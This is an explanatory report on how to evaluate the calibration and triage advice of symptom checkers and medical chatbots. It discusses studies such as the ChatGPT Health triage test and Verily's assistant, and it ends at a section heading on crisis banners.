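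*MedJev* (Lee, Sha and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of the same name that uses hospital records to estimate each patient's risk of dying during their stay. The model ranked patients by risk very well (AUROC 0.926), but its average estimate was 31%, when only 2.6% of patients died. Qwen3.5-2B, a much smaller model, had a lower expected calibration error (0.02, against 0.29 for MedJev) but ranked patients far worse (AUROC 0.711). A hospital would still do better to start with MedJev, because a simple adjustment can correct its probabilities but not a poor ranking.

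A "base rate" can be measured in different groups. Saley and colleagues could not compare the disease rates in their network with those in a reference network because their rates were for the general population, including healthy people, while the reference rates were for patients only.

### Getting a probability out of a language model

A tester first has to decide how to get a confidence number from the chatbot, and the easiest way is to ask for one. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, had each model answer a multiple-choice question, then showed it the answer and asked for a score from 0, "definitely uncertain", to 100, "definitely certain". This method works with any chatbot and imitates what a user might do. But the score isn't necessarily a probability, and Boie and colleagues point out that models may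 use the scale differently. A tester who wants probabilities should ask the chatbot for the probability of each disease.

Older models used little of the confidence scale. In *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of children's wrist X-rays, whether it was right or wrong. The stated confidence also depends on the prompt. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to the confidence score required in the ChatGPT Health study.

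Repeated sampling estimates a probability without asking the chatbot to rate its confidence on a scale. The tester asks the same question ten times, and if seven answers name strep throat, the tester records its probability as 70%. This measures consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong if every run shares the same bias or lacks the same fact. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave the same answer in all three runs for 46 of 52 cases but was right in only 40 cases per run, so at least six of the unanimous answers were wrong.

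An LLM generates text in short pieces called tokens and calculates a probability for each possible next token. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) describes how to convert these into probabilities for candidate diseases by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities of the tokens in each disease's name, then rescaling the results so that the candidates sum to 100%. The method takes little computation, but the result depends on how a disease is named. "Glandular fever" and "infectious mononucleosis" are the same illness and would split its probability between them. If the model reasons in writing first, the figure depends on that reasoning and can be close to 100% simply because the text has just stated an answer. Many providers also restrict access to token probabilities. When Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho requested them from GPT-6 Sol for *Jev in Medicine* (2026), they received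 incomplete data.

Recalibration starts from any of these numbers and corrects them with cases whose diagnosis is known. Platt scaling, a common method, fits two values, a and b:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

A value of a below 1 pulls extreme probabilities towards 50%. The shift b acts like a change in base rate. The correction from 47% to 7% above uses a = 1 and b = −2.4. The ranking stays the same as long as a is positive.

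Lee and colleagues used only 50 labelled hospital stays to cut MedJev's expected calibration error (ECE) for deaths from 0.286 to about 0.03. At a death rate of 2.6%, 50 stays include one or two deaths, so the fit could have corrected for little more than the rarity of death. That correction removed most of the error here, but it would not be enough for a checker that is overconfident about some diseases and underconfident about others.

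The cases used for recalibration have to resemble the cases the chatbot will be used on. When Lee and colleagues fitted a correction on exam questions and applied it to difficult diagnostic cases, the expected calibration error rose from 0.071 to 0.112. The recalibration cases must also stay out of the final test. *Beyond Uncertainty Reduction* (2026) used one group of 441 cases to choose the thresholds of an interactive diagnosis system and another 441 to calibrate it, and kept both apart from the test data.

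### How well current models know when they are right

The most useful recent results come from two studies run in September and October 2026. Both compared GPT-6 Sol, which stated its probabilities on request, with Jev 1.13 from TypeSafe AI. Jev is a "System One" model, which generates no text and returns a probability for each answer the tester supplies. TypeSafe AI trained it to make those probabilities match observed frequencies.

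| Test | Model | Mean stated probability | Correct | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 915 published diagnostic cases | GPT-6 Sol | 91% | 82% | 0.084 |
| | Jev 1.13 | 70% | 60% | 0.105 |
| 1,373 exam questions | GPT-6 Sol | 97% | 83% | 0.146 |
| | Jev 1.13 | 81% | 75% | 0.063 |
| 52 rheumatology cases | GPT-6 Sol | 81% | 77% | 0.074 |
| | Jev 1.13 | 66% | 50% | 0.174 |

Both models were overconfident in every row. On the exam questions, about three quarters of GPT-6 Sol's errors came from the 277 questions that had no real answer, including 100 about an organ that doesn't exist. It should have declined to choose an answer to these. It was right on 94.6% of the other questions.

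Jev had the better ECE on those questions, but this brought no practical benefit. When Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho kept only the half of the answers that each model was most confident about, both models were right about 94% of the time. On the 915 diagnostic cases, GPT-6 Sol's confidence was clearly better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. GPT-6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in 71% of the cases and was right in 91% of those. Jev stated at least 90% confidence in 17% of the cases and was right in only 76% of those.

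Calibration also differed between tasks within a single specialty. Jev's probabilities matched its accuracy almost exactly on rheumatology exam questions but were 16 points too high on rheumatology cases. Good calibration on exam questions is therefore weak evidence of good calibration in diagnosis. Boie and colleagues found similar variation between specialties in older models. The average ECE across six of them was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.060) and GPT-5 (0.063) were the best calibrated of the six, and GPT-4o (0.127) was the worst.

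The most worrying result for a symptom checker comes from 18 further rheumatology cases in which the correct disease was not among the options. Six of the nine model set-ups gave a wrong disease a probability of at least 90% in one or more of these cases. When Madrid-García and colleagues added "None of the above" as an option, GPT-6 Sol never chose it in these cases.

These figures are probably better than a user would get at home, because every diagnostic case came with a list of candidate diagnoses and the 915 cases also included examination findings and test results. OpenAI's older o1 model solved 61.9% of the full set of those cases when given the options and 31.1% without them. In an earlier test on the rheumatology cases, ten systems had to name the disease without a list, and every system's stated confidence exceeded its accuracy.

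### What is known about commercial checkers

No one seems to have published a reliability diagram, ECE or Brier score for a commercial symptom checker. *Comparison of Two Symptom Checkers (Ada and Symptoma) in the Emergency Department* (Knitza, Hasanaj and colleagues, 2024) comes closest. In 2021, patients in a German emergency department completed both checkers, and physicians who didn't know which checker had made each suggestion compared it with the discharge diagnosis. For the 437 patients, the study reports the average probability each checker gave its first suggestion, broken down by whether that suggestion was identical to the discharge diagnosis, plausible or different. The first row below gives overall averages calculated from those figures.

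| First suggestion | Ada | Symptoma |
|---|---|---|
| Mean stated probability, all patients | 42% | 80% |
| Mean when identical to the discharge diagnosis | 51% | 75% |
| Mean when different from it | 40% | 79% |
| Share identical | 14% | 4% |
| Share identical or plausible | 58% | 38% |

Symptoma's probabilities were far too high under either matching rule, and slightly higher when it was wrong than when it was right. Ada's 42% was three times too high if only an identical diagnosis counts as correct, but too low if a plausible one also counts. The strict rule is harsh because about a third of the discharge diagnoses were only a symptom, such as chest pain, or recorded that doctors had ruled something out. Ada's probabilities were higher when it was right (51%) than when it was wrong (40%), though that is a small difference for a user to act on. Both products may have changed in the years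 since.

*Comparison of physician and artificial intelligence-based symptom checker diagnostic accuracy* (Gräf, Knitza and colleagues, 2022) examined Ada's probabilities in 20 rheumatology cases. The probabilities were mostly higher for correct diagnoses than for wrong ones, but this pattern reversed in difficult cases, where the referring doctor had suspected the wrong disease. Users most need a warning in such cases. Doctors who read the same information weren't well calibrated either. The correct disease was among their first three diagnoses only 42% of the time, and their average confidence was 61% when it was and 55% when it wasn't.

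### Numbers, words or urgency levels

Users can misread even a correct probability. Someone who sees "6 out of 10" may take it as a score for how serious the illness is, or assume that the other four people were healthy, when they may have had something worse. To check whether users understand the number and whether it affects their decision, a tester can ask them how many of 100 people who get the same message have the disease, and what they would do next.

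Boie and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which users relied less uncritically on an LLM's answers when it expressed uncertainty. This gives some support for showing uncertainty in some form, though not necessarily as a percentage.

*Aletheia* (2026), a diagnostic aid for clinicians in poorly equipped clinics, avoids percentages because its ECE was 0.275, with the worst calibration for the most dangerous diseases, and on the reasoning that people will read any number beside a diagnosis as a probability. It instead lists the diseases in order, each with a proportional bar and a severity label. The argument against percentages is even stronger for laypeople, who can't check a number against clinical experience. However, the bars are a weakness in the design, because a reader can still interpret a bar that is four-fifths full as 80%.

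Describing probabilities in words implies less precision than giving percentages. Visiba Care converts its percentages into five levels: "very likely", "likely", "quite likely", "reasonable" and "not likely, but should be taken into account". The last is more helpful than "3%" because it includes advice not to ignore the disease. But people interpret such words differently, so one user may take "likely" to mean 55% and another 90%. It is also not obvious that "quite likely" ranks below "likely", or that "reasonable" is a probability at all.

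Developers should check calibration even when a chatbot states probabilities in words. A tester can collect every diagnosis labelled "likely" and count how many were right. If 70% are right for sore throats but 20% for chest pain, the label is misleading however users interpret it. The developer should also state which percentages each word covers, so that the tester can compare the results with them.

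A user who sees only 90% for a cold and 7% for an abscess beside the airway could easily overlook the abscess, which needs urgent care. Showing an urgency level avoids much of this problem because it can take harm into account as well as probability. Filtering the list of conditions can also mislead users. K Health hides conditions it classes as non-serious and, depending on the condition, those with a probability of about 5% or less. A user whose symptoms most likely have a harmless cause may therefore see only the more serious alternatives and assume the first one is the probable diagnosis.

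## Measuring advice on how urgently to seek care

A chatbot's urgency advice and the reference answer come from the same short list, usually emergency care, an appointment or self-care, so testers can easily check whether they match. But some errors do more harm than others. Someone told to rest through a heart attack may die, which is far worse than losing an evening at the hospital with a cold. Testers therefore have to count advice that is too urgent separately from advice that is not urgent enough, and decide how much worse one error is than the other.

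### Four measures from one table

*Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* (Patwardhan, 2026) tests the Personal Health Assistant, a chatbot from the health company Verily that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. Verily funded the study and employed all its authors. They generated the cases using an LLM and a telephone-triage manual for nurses, and a simulated patient answered the chatbot's questions. For each case, three to five physicians who could not see the chatbot's advice voted on the reference urgency level, with ties going to the more urgent level. The table shows the 770 cases for which the vote produced a level.

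| Reference level | Advised immediate care | Advised an appointment | Advised self-care | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 378 | 27 | 1 | 406 |
| Non-urgent | 17 | 232 | 56 | 305 |
| Self-care | 0 | 23 | 36 | 59 |

Four measures come straight from such a table:

accuracy at a level = cases at that level with the right advice ÷ all cases at that level

under-triage at a level = cases at that level with less urgent advice ÷ all cases at that level

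over-triage at a level = cases at that level with more urgent advice ÷ all cases at that level

share of safe advice = cases with the right or more urgent advice ÷ all cases

Accuracy was 93% for urgent cases, 76% for non-urgent cases and 61% for self-care cases. Under-triage was 6.9% for urgent cases (28 of 406) and 18.4% for non-urgent cases (56 of 305). The advice was safe in 89% of all cases (686 of 770).

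The over-triage rate depends heavily on which cases are in the denominator. Verily pooled non-urgent and self-care cases and reported over-triage in 40 of 364, or 11%. The rate was 6% for non-urgent cases and 39% for self-care cases. The pooled rate is low because the set contained five times as many non-urgent cases as self-care cases.

The share of safe advice means little without the over-triage rate, since a program that sends everybody to an emergency department scores 100%. Researchers also disagree about what "safe" means. According to *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, some count any advice at least as urgent as the reference answer, others count advice that leads to no adverse event, and some want the definition to account for the fear that overly urgent advice causes.

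A safety score can miss dangerous advice if it defines "safe" too loosely. In *IyawoBench v2.0*, Gabriel and Olawuyi (2026) tested three models on 200 synthetic fever cases modelled on patients at Nigerian health centres. Both authors work for Iyawo Health, a company that runs a triage platform in Nigeria. For patients who needed immediate referral, their earlier safety score accepted any advice except treatment on the spot, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small and old model, scored 100%. But it had told 77 of those 100 patients to go to hospital "today" instead of "now", so its accuracy for emergencies was 23%.

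### How an average hides missed emergencies

*Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, the five-year follow-up of the 2015 audit, is now out of date as a guide to products, but it shows how much an almost unchanged average can hide. For the follow-up, university researchers had one research assistant without clinical training enter the audit's cases. For each year, the table covers the apps that could recommend self-care.

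| | 2015, 11 apps | 2020, 17 apps |
|---|---|---|
| Right level, all cases | 61% | 59% |
| Emergencies sent to emergency care | 79% | 57% |
| Appointment cases sent to emergency care | 32% | 13% |
| Self-care cases sent to emergency care | 18% | 3% |

The apps tested in 2020 were less cautious than those in the earlier sample. They sent fewer people to hospital needlessly but missed far more emergencies, so the overall score barely changed. Part of the shift comes from the choice of apps, because only eight were in both samples. Even when an app put the correct disease first, its urgency advice was wrong 38% of the time.

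A less accurate system can be the better choice if it misses fewer urgent cases. Of the 11 models that Hua and colleagues tested with a short safety instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest accuracy (64%) and GPT-5.5 came eighth (56%). But Claude Haiku 4.5 failed to recommend urgent care in 12 of the 51 cases that needed it, compared with 5 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 recommended urgent care needlessly in 36 of the other 218 cases, compared with 18 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Choosing GPT-5.5 therefore avoids 7 misses but adds 18 false alarms, which is better overall if a miss is more than about 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm.

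That break-even figure applies only to the test's mix of cases, about a fifth of which were urgent. If 3% of users needed urgent care, the same error rates would give about 19 extra alarms for each miss avoided. A tester who weights errors by harm therefore has to apply the weights to the mix of cases expected among users. The difference between 5 and 12 misses is also uncertain, because the test included only 51 urgent cases.

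Harm weights can also be turned into a rule for individual patients. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, use the standard result from decision theory that a system should recommend emergency care when the probability of an emergency exceeds

harm of a needless referral ÷ (harm of a needless referral + harm of a missed emergency)

If a miss is ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the threshold is 1 in 11, or about 9%, and the sore-throat patient with a 7% chance of an abscess would stay at home. If a miss is a hundred times as bad, the threshold is about 1% and she should go.

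Yamin and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University asked six models for the probability of an emergency and, in a separate query, for their advice. They then calculated the ratio of harm from a missed emergency to harm from a false alarm that best explained each model's decisions. The models were good at ranking cases by urgency, but their implied ratios varied widely, even between reasoning settings of the same model. Telling a model how much worse a missed emergency is usually changed its advice. GPT-5.4 followed the stated ratio closely, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 changed their advice in the right direction but less than asked, and GPT-5-mini with minimal reasoning barely changed its advice.

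A system may miss emergencies because it fails to recognise them, or because it recognises the risk but sets its threshold too high. A better prompt can correct the threshold but won't supply missing medical knowledge. Testers can tell which problem a system has by running the same cases at several stated ratios and plotting missed emergencies against needless referrals.

Gabriel and Olawuyi scored each system under three tables of harm weights and reported a different winner for each. A program that refers every patient immediately won when missed emergencies mattered most, Llama 3.1 8B won when hospital capacity mattered most, and Llama 3.3 70B won under a "balanced" table. The last result doesn't follow from their figures. Applying the printed balanced weights to the printed results gives Claude Sonnet 4.6 between 0.7 and 0.9 points of harm per case and Llama 3.3 70B between 0.9 and 1.0,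 so Claude should have won. Anyone who publishes a weighted score should also print the full table of errors so that readers can check the calculation and try other weights.

### The same system with 1,000 users

Suppose 1,000 people use a symptom checker and 3% of them have an emergency. The checker catches 90% of the emergencies and wrongly sends 20% of the others to emergency care.

| | Sent to emergency care | Not sent | Total |
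|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| No emergency | 194 | 776 | 970 |
| Total | 221 | 779 | 1,000 |

The checker misses three emergencies and sends 194 people needlessly. Of the 221 people it sends, 27 have an emergency, so only 12% of its emergency advice is right. On a test set in which one case in three is an emergency, as in the 2015 audit, the same checker would be right about 69% of the time when it recommends emergency care. Nothing about the checker has changed except the people using it:

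share of emergency advice that is right = caught × base rate ÷ (caught × base rate + over-triaged × (1 − base rate))

When emergencies are rare, the share of people sent to emergency care who have an emergency depends mainly on the over-triage rate. Catching all 30 emergencies would raise this share only from 12% to 13%, while halving the over-triage rate would raise it to 22%. Reassurance is much more reliable, since only about 1 in 260 of the people not sent to emergency care has an emergency. However, the advice may leave the three people whose emergencies it misses worse off than no advice would.

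This checker correctly judges whether users need emergency care for 803 of 1,000 expected users. A program that never sent anyone to emergency care would be right for 970, even though it would miss all 30 users who need it. Reporting counts per 1,000 expected users makes this absurd result easy to see and lets a clinic see how many patients to expect.

### Checkers, language models and unaided laypeople

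The 2025 review, from the Technical University of Berlin, compared symptom checkers and LLMs with the people who might use them. It covered 19 studies, 17 of which had a high or unclear risk of bias in at least one respect. Overall accuracy ranged from 11.5% to 90.0% for individual checkers, from 57.8% to 76.0% for LLMs and from 47.3% to 62.4% for laypeople deciding alone. Average accuracy at each level of urgency is more informative than these overall ranges.

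| Reference level | Symptom checkers | LLMs | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 74.5% | 66.7% | 67.9% |
| Non-emergency | 69.7% | 94.1% | 70.8% |
| Self-care | 42.1% | 10.8% | 35.6% |

The LLMs, from the GPT-3 and GPT-4 generation, told nearly everyone to see a doctor, so they scored high on cases that needed an appointment and very low on cases that didn't. The reviewers conclude that laypeople find it hardest to decide whether to seek care at all and need more help with this than with recognising emergencies. They also conclude that LLMs were of little use for that decision.

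Later models improved on self-care without becoming more accurate overall. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) gave 22 OpenAI models the 45 cases from Reddit, ten times each. The most accurate was o1-mini, an early reasoning model, which got 74% right. The newest, GPT-5.2 with reasoning, got only 52% right, and in all but one of its 217 errors the advice was too urgent. At most 130 of these errors could have been on self-care cases, so it must have recommended emergency care in at least 86 of its 300 answers on appointment cases. OpenAI has released several models since.

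This test provides little evidence about missed emergencies, because only two of its 45 cases were emergencies. Kopka and colleagues found that taking the least urgent of ten answers raised accuracy by an average of 4 percentage points, and they suggest that developers could combine answers in this way. But a rule that lowers urgency was likely to raise accuracy on a test with so few emergencies. GPT-5 failed to recognise one of the two emergencies in some runs, so it would have missed that emergency under this rule.

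Unaided laypeople are the right comparison for a product that people use at home before contacting anyone. In *Benchmarking Triage Capability of Symptom Checkers Against That of Medical Laypersons*, 91 US adults judged the 2015 cases and averaged 60.9%, against 58% for the 15 checkers in the audit. Most of the adults outperformed all but five of the checkers. The 2020 follow-up scored two decisions separately. Four of its 22 apps beat the typical layperson at telling who needs emergency care, five at telling who needs care at all, and none at both. A developer can therefore claim to beat laypeople by choosing which decision to report, so the protocol should specify the decision in advance.

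### Cases that telephone nurses got wrong

Comparing a checker with laypeople sets too low a standard if the checker is meant to replace or precede a call to a nurse. Several studies instead treat the nurse's decision as the reference answer. *Triage Accuracy and the Safety of User-Initiated Symptom Assessment* (2024) compared the Finnish national service Omaolo with nurses in real use and found that exact agreement averaged 53.7%. Such a figure can't show whether the checker or the nurse was right. To find out, physicians have to judge both pieces of advice without knowing which came from the nurse.

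*Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* uses serious mistakes by nurses to test a symptom checker. Swedish health providers must report events that harmed or could have harmed a patient. The researchers, whose affiliations include the Stockholm company Platform24 Healthcare, collected 146 reports about wrong telephone advice from 2010 to 2021. They turned 69 into vignettes and had seven physicians enter each one into a rule-based checker that most Swedish regions use. In the 390 sessions left after exclusions, the checker's advice matched the reference level of urgency 91% of the time and was at least that urgent 94% of the time.

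Testing the checker on situations in which triage is known to fail is an excellent idea, but three features of the design make the result look better than it is. The reference level came from the national triage protocol, on which the checker's own rules are based, so the test mostly measured whether the software reproduces that protocol. The researchers also left out extremely atypical cases, reasoning that no one following the protocol could have caught them. And about three quarters of the remaining cases needed immediate care, which favours a cautious system. The checker recommended waiting too long in 14 of the 64 sessions on cases that needed care within a few hours.

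All 14 came from two nearly identical vignettes about children who were very thirsty or urinating a lot, which can be signs of diabetes. The developers had deliberately lowered the urgency to "within 24 hours" if the child had no other warning signs. Whether that was an error or a sensible refinement is a medical question that can't be settled from the score.

The researchers selected cases that nurses had got wrong, so nurses would score close to zero on them. The figures therefore don't show that the checker is better than a nurse. A fair comparison would add calls that nurses handled well and count how many of those the checker gets wrong.

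### Psychiatric emergencies

Most triage tests contain few psychiatric cases, where urgency depends more on what people say about their thoughts and behaviour than on measurable signs. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested models released up to March 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The UK AI Security Institute paid for the study, and Microsoft paid for the clinicians' ratings. Two authors are Microsoft employees who own its stock, and a third is a contractor there.

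GPT-5.4 wrote 112 vignettes at four levels of urgency: routine care, assessment within a week, assessment within 24 to 48 hours, and immediate assessment. A psychiatrist checked every vignette. Each chatbot then received a single long message with every relevant fact and chose a level.

The chatbots under-triaged emergencies in 23 of 415 answers (5.5%), each time advising assessment within 24 to 48 hours. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.8% to 15.9%, because the answers come from only 28 emergency vignettes. In their explanations, the chatbots often described the person as deteriorating badly but cited the lack of active suicidal intent or violence. They stated high confidence in all 23 answers.

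Of the 786 wrong answers, 763 were too urgent. Accuracy was lowest for people who needed an assessment within a week, at 19.6%, which is worse than guessing at random among the four levels. Some of these errors may be matters of opinion, since clinicians disagreed most about the middle levels. But the chatbots did worst at this level even on cases where the clinicians largely agreed.

Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more. Weilnhammer and colleagues attribute much of the error to where each chatbot sets the thresholds between urgency levels, since the chatbots ranked the cases similarly. When the researchers shifted each chatbot's labels by a fixed rule, accuracy improved and the chatbots caught as many emergencies as before, which suggests that some of the over-triage did not make them safer. The rule still needs testing on new cases, because the researchers tried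 it only on reworded versions of the same ones.

### Setting limits before the test

Verily set three limits before it had results for its assistant, and required the upper end of each 95% interval to fall below the corresponding limit. Setting limits in advance matters because a developer can nearly always find a flattering figure once the results are in. Verily, for example, could have announced that its assistant was right in 84% of cases and safe in 89%.

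| Error | Limit | Result | 95% interval | Limit met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage, urgent cases | 5% | 6.9% | 4.6–9.8% | No |
| Under-triage, non-urgent cases | 15% | 18.4% | 14.2–23.2% | No |
| Over-triage | 30% | 11.0% | 8.0–14.7% | Yes |

Under the rule about intervals, the assistant could miss at most 11 of the 406 urgent cases (2.7%) and still show that its true miss rate was below 5%, but it missed 28.

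Of the assistant's 28 misses, 25 were among the 94 urgent cases that divided the physicians. The other 3 were among the 312 cases that all the physicians agreed were urgent. A competent doctor might arguably have given the same advice in many of the 25, but patients whose symptoms divide doctors will also use the product, and they have more reason than most to want a cautious answer. A different rule for breaking ties lowers the miss rate to 5.6%, but the assistant still fails.

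The limits rest on thin evidence. Patwardhan explains that no authority has defined acceptable error rates for adults seeking advice remotely. Verily borrowed from guidance for trauma care and from earlier triage studies, and accepted that no system can catch every emergency without an examination. The borrowed percentages do not show how the limits would affect the product's own users. If 3% of users had emergencies, a checker exactly at the 5% and 30% limits would miss one or two emergencies per 1,000 users and give 291 people advice that was too urgent.

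It is better for the developer to derive the limits from three numbers: how many users are likely to have an emergency, how often they or the telephone line would miss one without the product, and how many needless referrals are acceptable for each emergency caught. The limits may differ between places, as Yamin and colleagues point out. Staff at a crowded city hospital, staff at a remote clinic and an anxious parent at midnight can reasonably want different trade-offs. Over-triage of self-care cases also needs its own limit, and Verily's assistant would have failed one set at 30%. If a product fails, the developer should test the corrected version on new cases, because reusing the old ones would only check whether the known errors are gone.

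### Whether cautious advice overloads clinics

Critics of cautious systems argue that needless referrals harm other patients. Hua and colleagues cite research linking crowded emergency departments to delayed care and adverse events, so a checker that sends too many people there may harm the patients it is meant to protect. Users who receive repeated false alarms may also stop believing the warnings. Easing pressure on health services is one of the main reasons for offering these tools. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* gives an estimate of more than $4 billion a year for the value of directing patients in the United States to more suitable care. Yet the 2025 review cites an evaluation in England's National Health Service that found no apparent reduction in the use of care.

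The usual reply, made in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026), is that a single catastrophic miss outweighs many false alarms. That is surely true up to some number of false alarms, and the disagreement is over how many. In the 1,000-user example, the checker sends about seven people to emergency care needlessly for every emergency it catches, which most people would probably accept. But as a system gets closer to catching every emergency, each additional catch requires more needless visits. If catching one more emergency meant sending another 10% of the 970 users who have no emergency, it would add 97 needless visits.

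A stronger reply is that over-triage doesn't always add visits, because many of the people whom a checker sends needlessly would have gone anyway. Suppose 500 of 1,000 users could look after themselves. If everyone followed the advice, the review's averages imply that 322 of those 500 would seek care after deciding alone, about 290 after using a questionnaire checker and 446 after asking one of the older LLMs. The questionnaire checker would therefore prevent about 32 visits despite its over-triage, and the LLM would add about 124.

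Between 55% and 100% of callers to the Swedish telephone line followed its advice, depending on the setting and the urgency. Because some people don't follow advice, an evaluator who wants to know whether a cautious system burdens clinics has to count the visits people make with and without it.

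## How the format of a test changes its result

A triage table records one urgency level per answer. Questionnaire-based symptom checkers give a single level, but chatbots write paragraphs, ask questions and attach conditions. A tester therefore has to require the chatbot to give one level or decide afterwards which level its answer fits, and both methods can distort the score.

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) required the chatbot to pick an answer and found that it under-triaged 52% of emergencies. *Nature Medicine* published the study on 23 February, less than seven weeks after OpenAI launched the product, and news outlets in the United States and Britain repeated the 52% figure. That figure is accurate for the answers given in the test but is a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health fails in emergencies.

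### One letter and no questions

The researchers, most of them at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York, wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each. One version gave only symptoms and medical history. The other added laboratory values, vital signs and examination findings. They put each of the 60 versions to ChatGPT Health in 16 variants, covering every combination of four factors: the patient's race (Black or unstated), the patient's gender (man or woman), whether the patient mentioned a friend or relative who played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to care, such as having no insurance. This produced 960 answers.

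Five team members typed the prompts into the website between 9 and 11 January 2026. According to the study log, the underlying model was GPT-5-mini with thinking, which is now several generations old.

Three physicians independently set the reference levels from clinical guidelines and agreed closely (kappa 0.90). Half the vignettes had a single correct level, and the rest had two neighbouring levels that counted as correct.

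Every prompt ended with the same rules. ChatGPT Health had to use only the information in the message. It had to give an explanation of at most 150 words, one letter and a confidence percentage:

- A: monitor at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency room now

A chatbot that would normally ask questions first still had to choose a letter. This format makes answers easy to compare because nobody has to interpret them, but it doesn't allow "it depends" or "see a doctor today". A chatbot that would recommend seeing a doctor within a few hours has to choose either the more urgent D or the less urgent C.

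### Where the 52% comes from

Only two of the 30 scenarios were clear emergencies: an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of someone who lacks insulin. Each had two versions with 16 variants per version, giving 64 answers in total. ChatGPT Health chose C instead of D in 33 of them and never chose A or B.

| Emergency | Missed, with test results | Missed, symptoms only | Total missed |
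|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 28 of 32 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 5 of 32 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 | 0 of 128 |

The researchers tested the four conditions in the last row on 27 January, after a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies. OpenAI may have changed the model by then, and the 52% excludes these answers. Including them would make the miss rate 17% (33 of 192). Neither percentage estimates the miss rate among users, because each is an average over the conditions the researchers chose. The results for individual conditions are more informative. ChatGPT Health nearly always missed this asthma attack, sometimes missed ketoacidosis and never missed the four textbook emergencies.

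The 64 answers also aren't 64 independent cases. Sixteen of them describe the same patient with the same symptoms, and the changes between variants barely affected the answers. In the published peer review, one reviewer objected that the chatbot had not really been tested 960 times, and Ramaswamy and colleagues agreed.

A standard formula for clustered samples gives the number of unrelated cases that would carry the same information:

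effective number = answers ÷ (1 + (answers per vignette − 1) × ρ)

ρ measures how alike the answers to one vignette are, from 0 (no more alike than answers to different vignettes) to 1 (identical). The counts in the table give a ρ of about 0.62, so the 64 answers carry as much information as 64 ÷ (1 + 15 × 0.62), or about six, independent answers. Even six is too high, since the four vignettes come from only two scenarios. If all 64 answers had been independent, the 95% interval around the 52% would run from about 40% to 63%. With six independent answers, three of them misses, it runs from 12% to 88%.

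The result also depends heavily on which level of care is treated as correct for the asthma attack. The patient is 36, has been wheezing for 12 hours and has used a rescue inhaler four times with partial relief. The version with test results adds slightly low oxygen and slightly raised carbon dioxide, which the researchers read as a sign of approaching respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health typically replied that the patient could still speak in full sentences but needed prompt medical attention. Ramaswamy said that any doctor would send this patient to the emergency room (Medical Economics, *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test*, 2026). But a physician who later audited a replication of the study did not think the emergency room was the only defensible answer.

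For many other serious conditions, including a suspected blood clot in the leg, the study accepted either C or D. If its physicians had also accepted either answer for the asthma attack, only the ketoacidosis answers would still have counted as misses, for a miss rate of 5 of 32, or 16%. The strongest argument for D is the raised carbon dioxide, but that was measured by a blood gas test, and someone who has just had one is normally already in medical care. The version without test results is closer to what a person at home could type, and its reference level is more open to dispute.

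The ketoacidosis misses are fewer but harder to excuse. All five occurred when the message included the laboratory results. In the published explanations, ChatGPT Health recognised possible or early ketoacidosis, called some of the other values reassuring and told the patient to see a doctor soon, although even mild ketoacidosis needs emergency treatment.

### Home care, a reassuring remark, race and gender

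Four scenarios described problems that people can monitor at home, such as a viral sore throat. ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor in 83 of 128 answers (65%). The rate was 34% when the message included normal test results and 95% when it gave only symptoms, which are usually all that people at home have. Of the 83 answers, 31 were about a young adult with bright red rectal bleeding. Advice to mention this to a doctor within a few weeks counted as an error, though many people would consider it sensible.

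The remark from a friend or relative had a clear effect only on vignettes with two acceptable levels. With the remark, 32 of 240 answers differed from the answer to the plain version, compared with 8 of 240 without it (odds ratio 11.7, 95% interval 3.7 to 36.6). Of these 40 changed answers, 21 were less urgent and 19 more urgent. The remark made the advice less stable, but there is little evidence that it made the advice less urgent. On the clear cases that needed care within 48 hours or sooner, ChatGPT Health under-triaged slightly less often with the remark (15 of 112 answers) than without it (20 of 112).

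The study found no significant effect of race or gender, but it was too small to rule out a large one. In those same clear cases, ChatGPT Health under-triaged in 19 of 112 answers for Black patients and 16 of 112 for the others. The counts were also 19 for women and 16 for men. Each comparison gives an odds ratio of 1.96 with a 95% interval from 0.51 to 7.53, so the odds of under-triage for Black patients could be about half those of other patients or more than seven times as high. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that this does not demonstrate equal treatment.

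### The crisis banner

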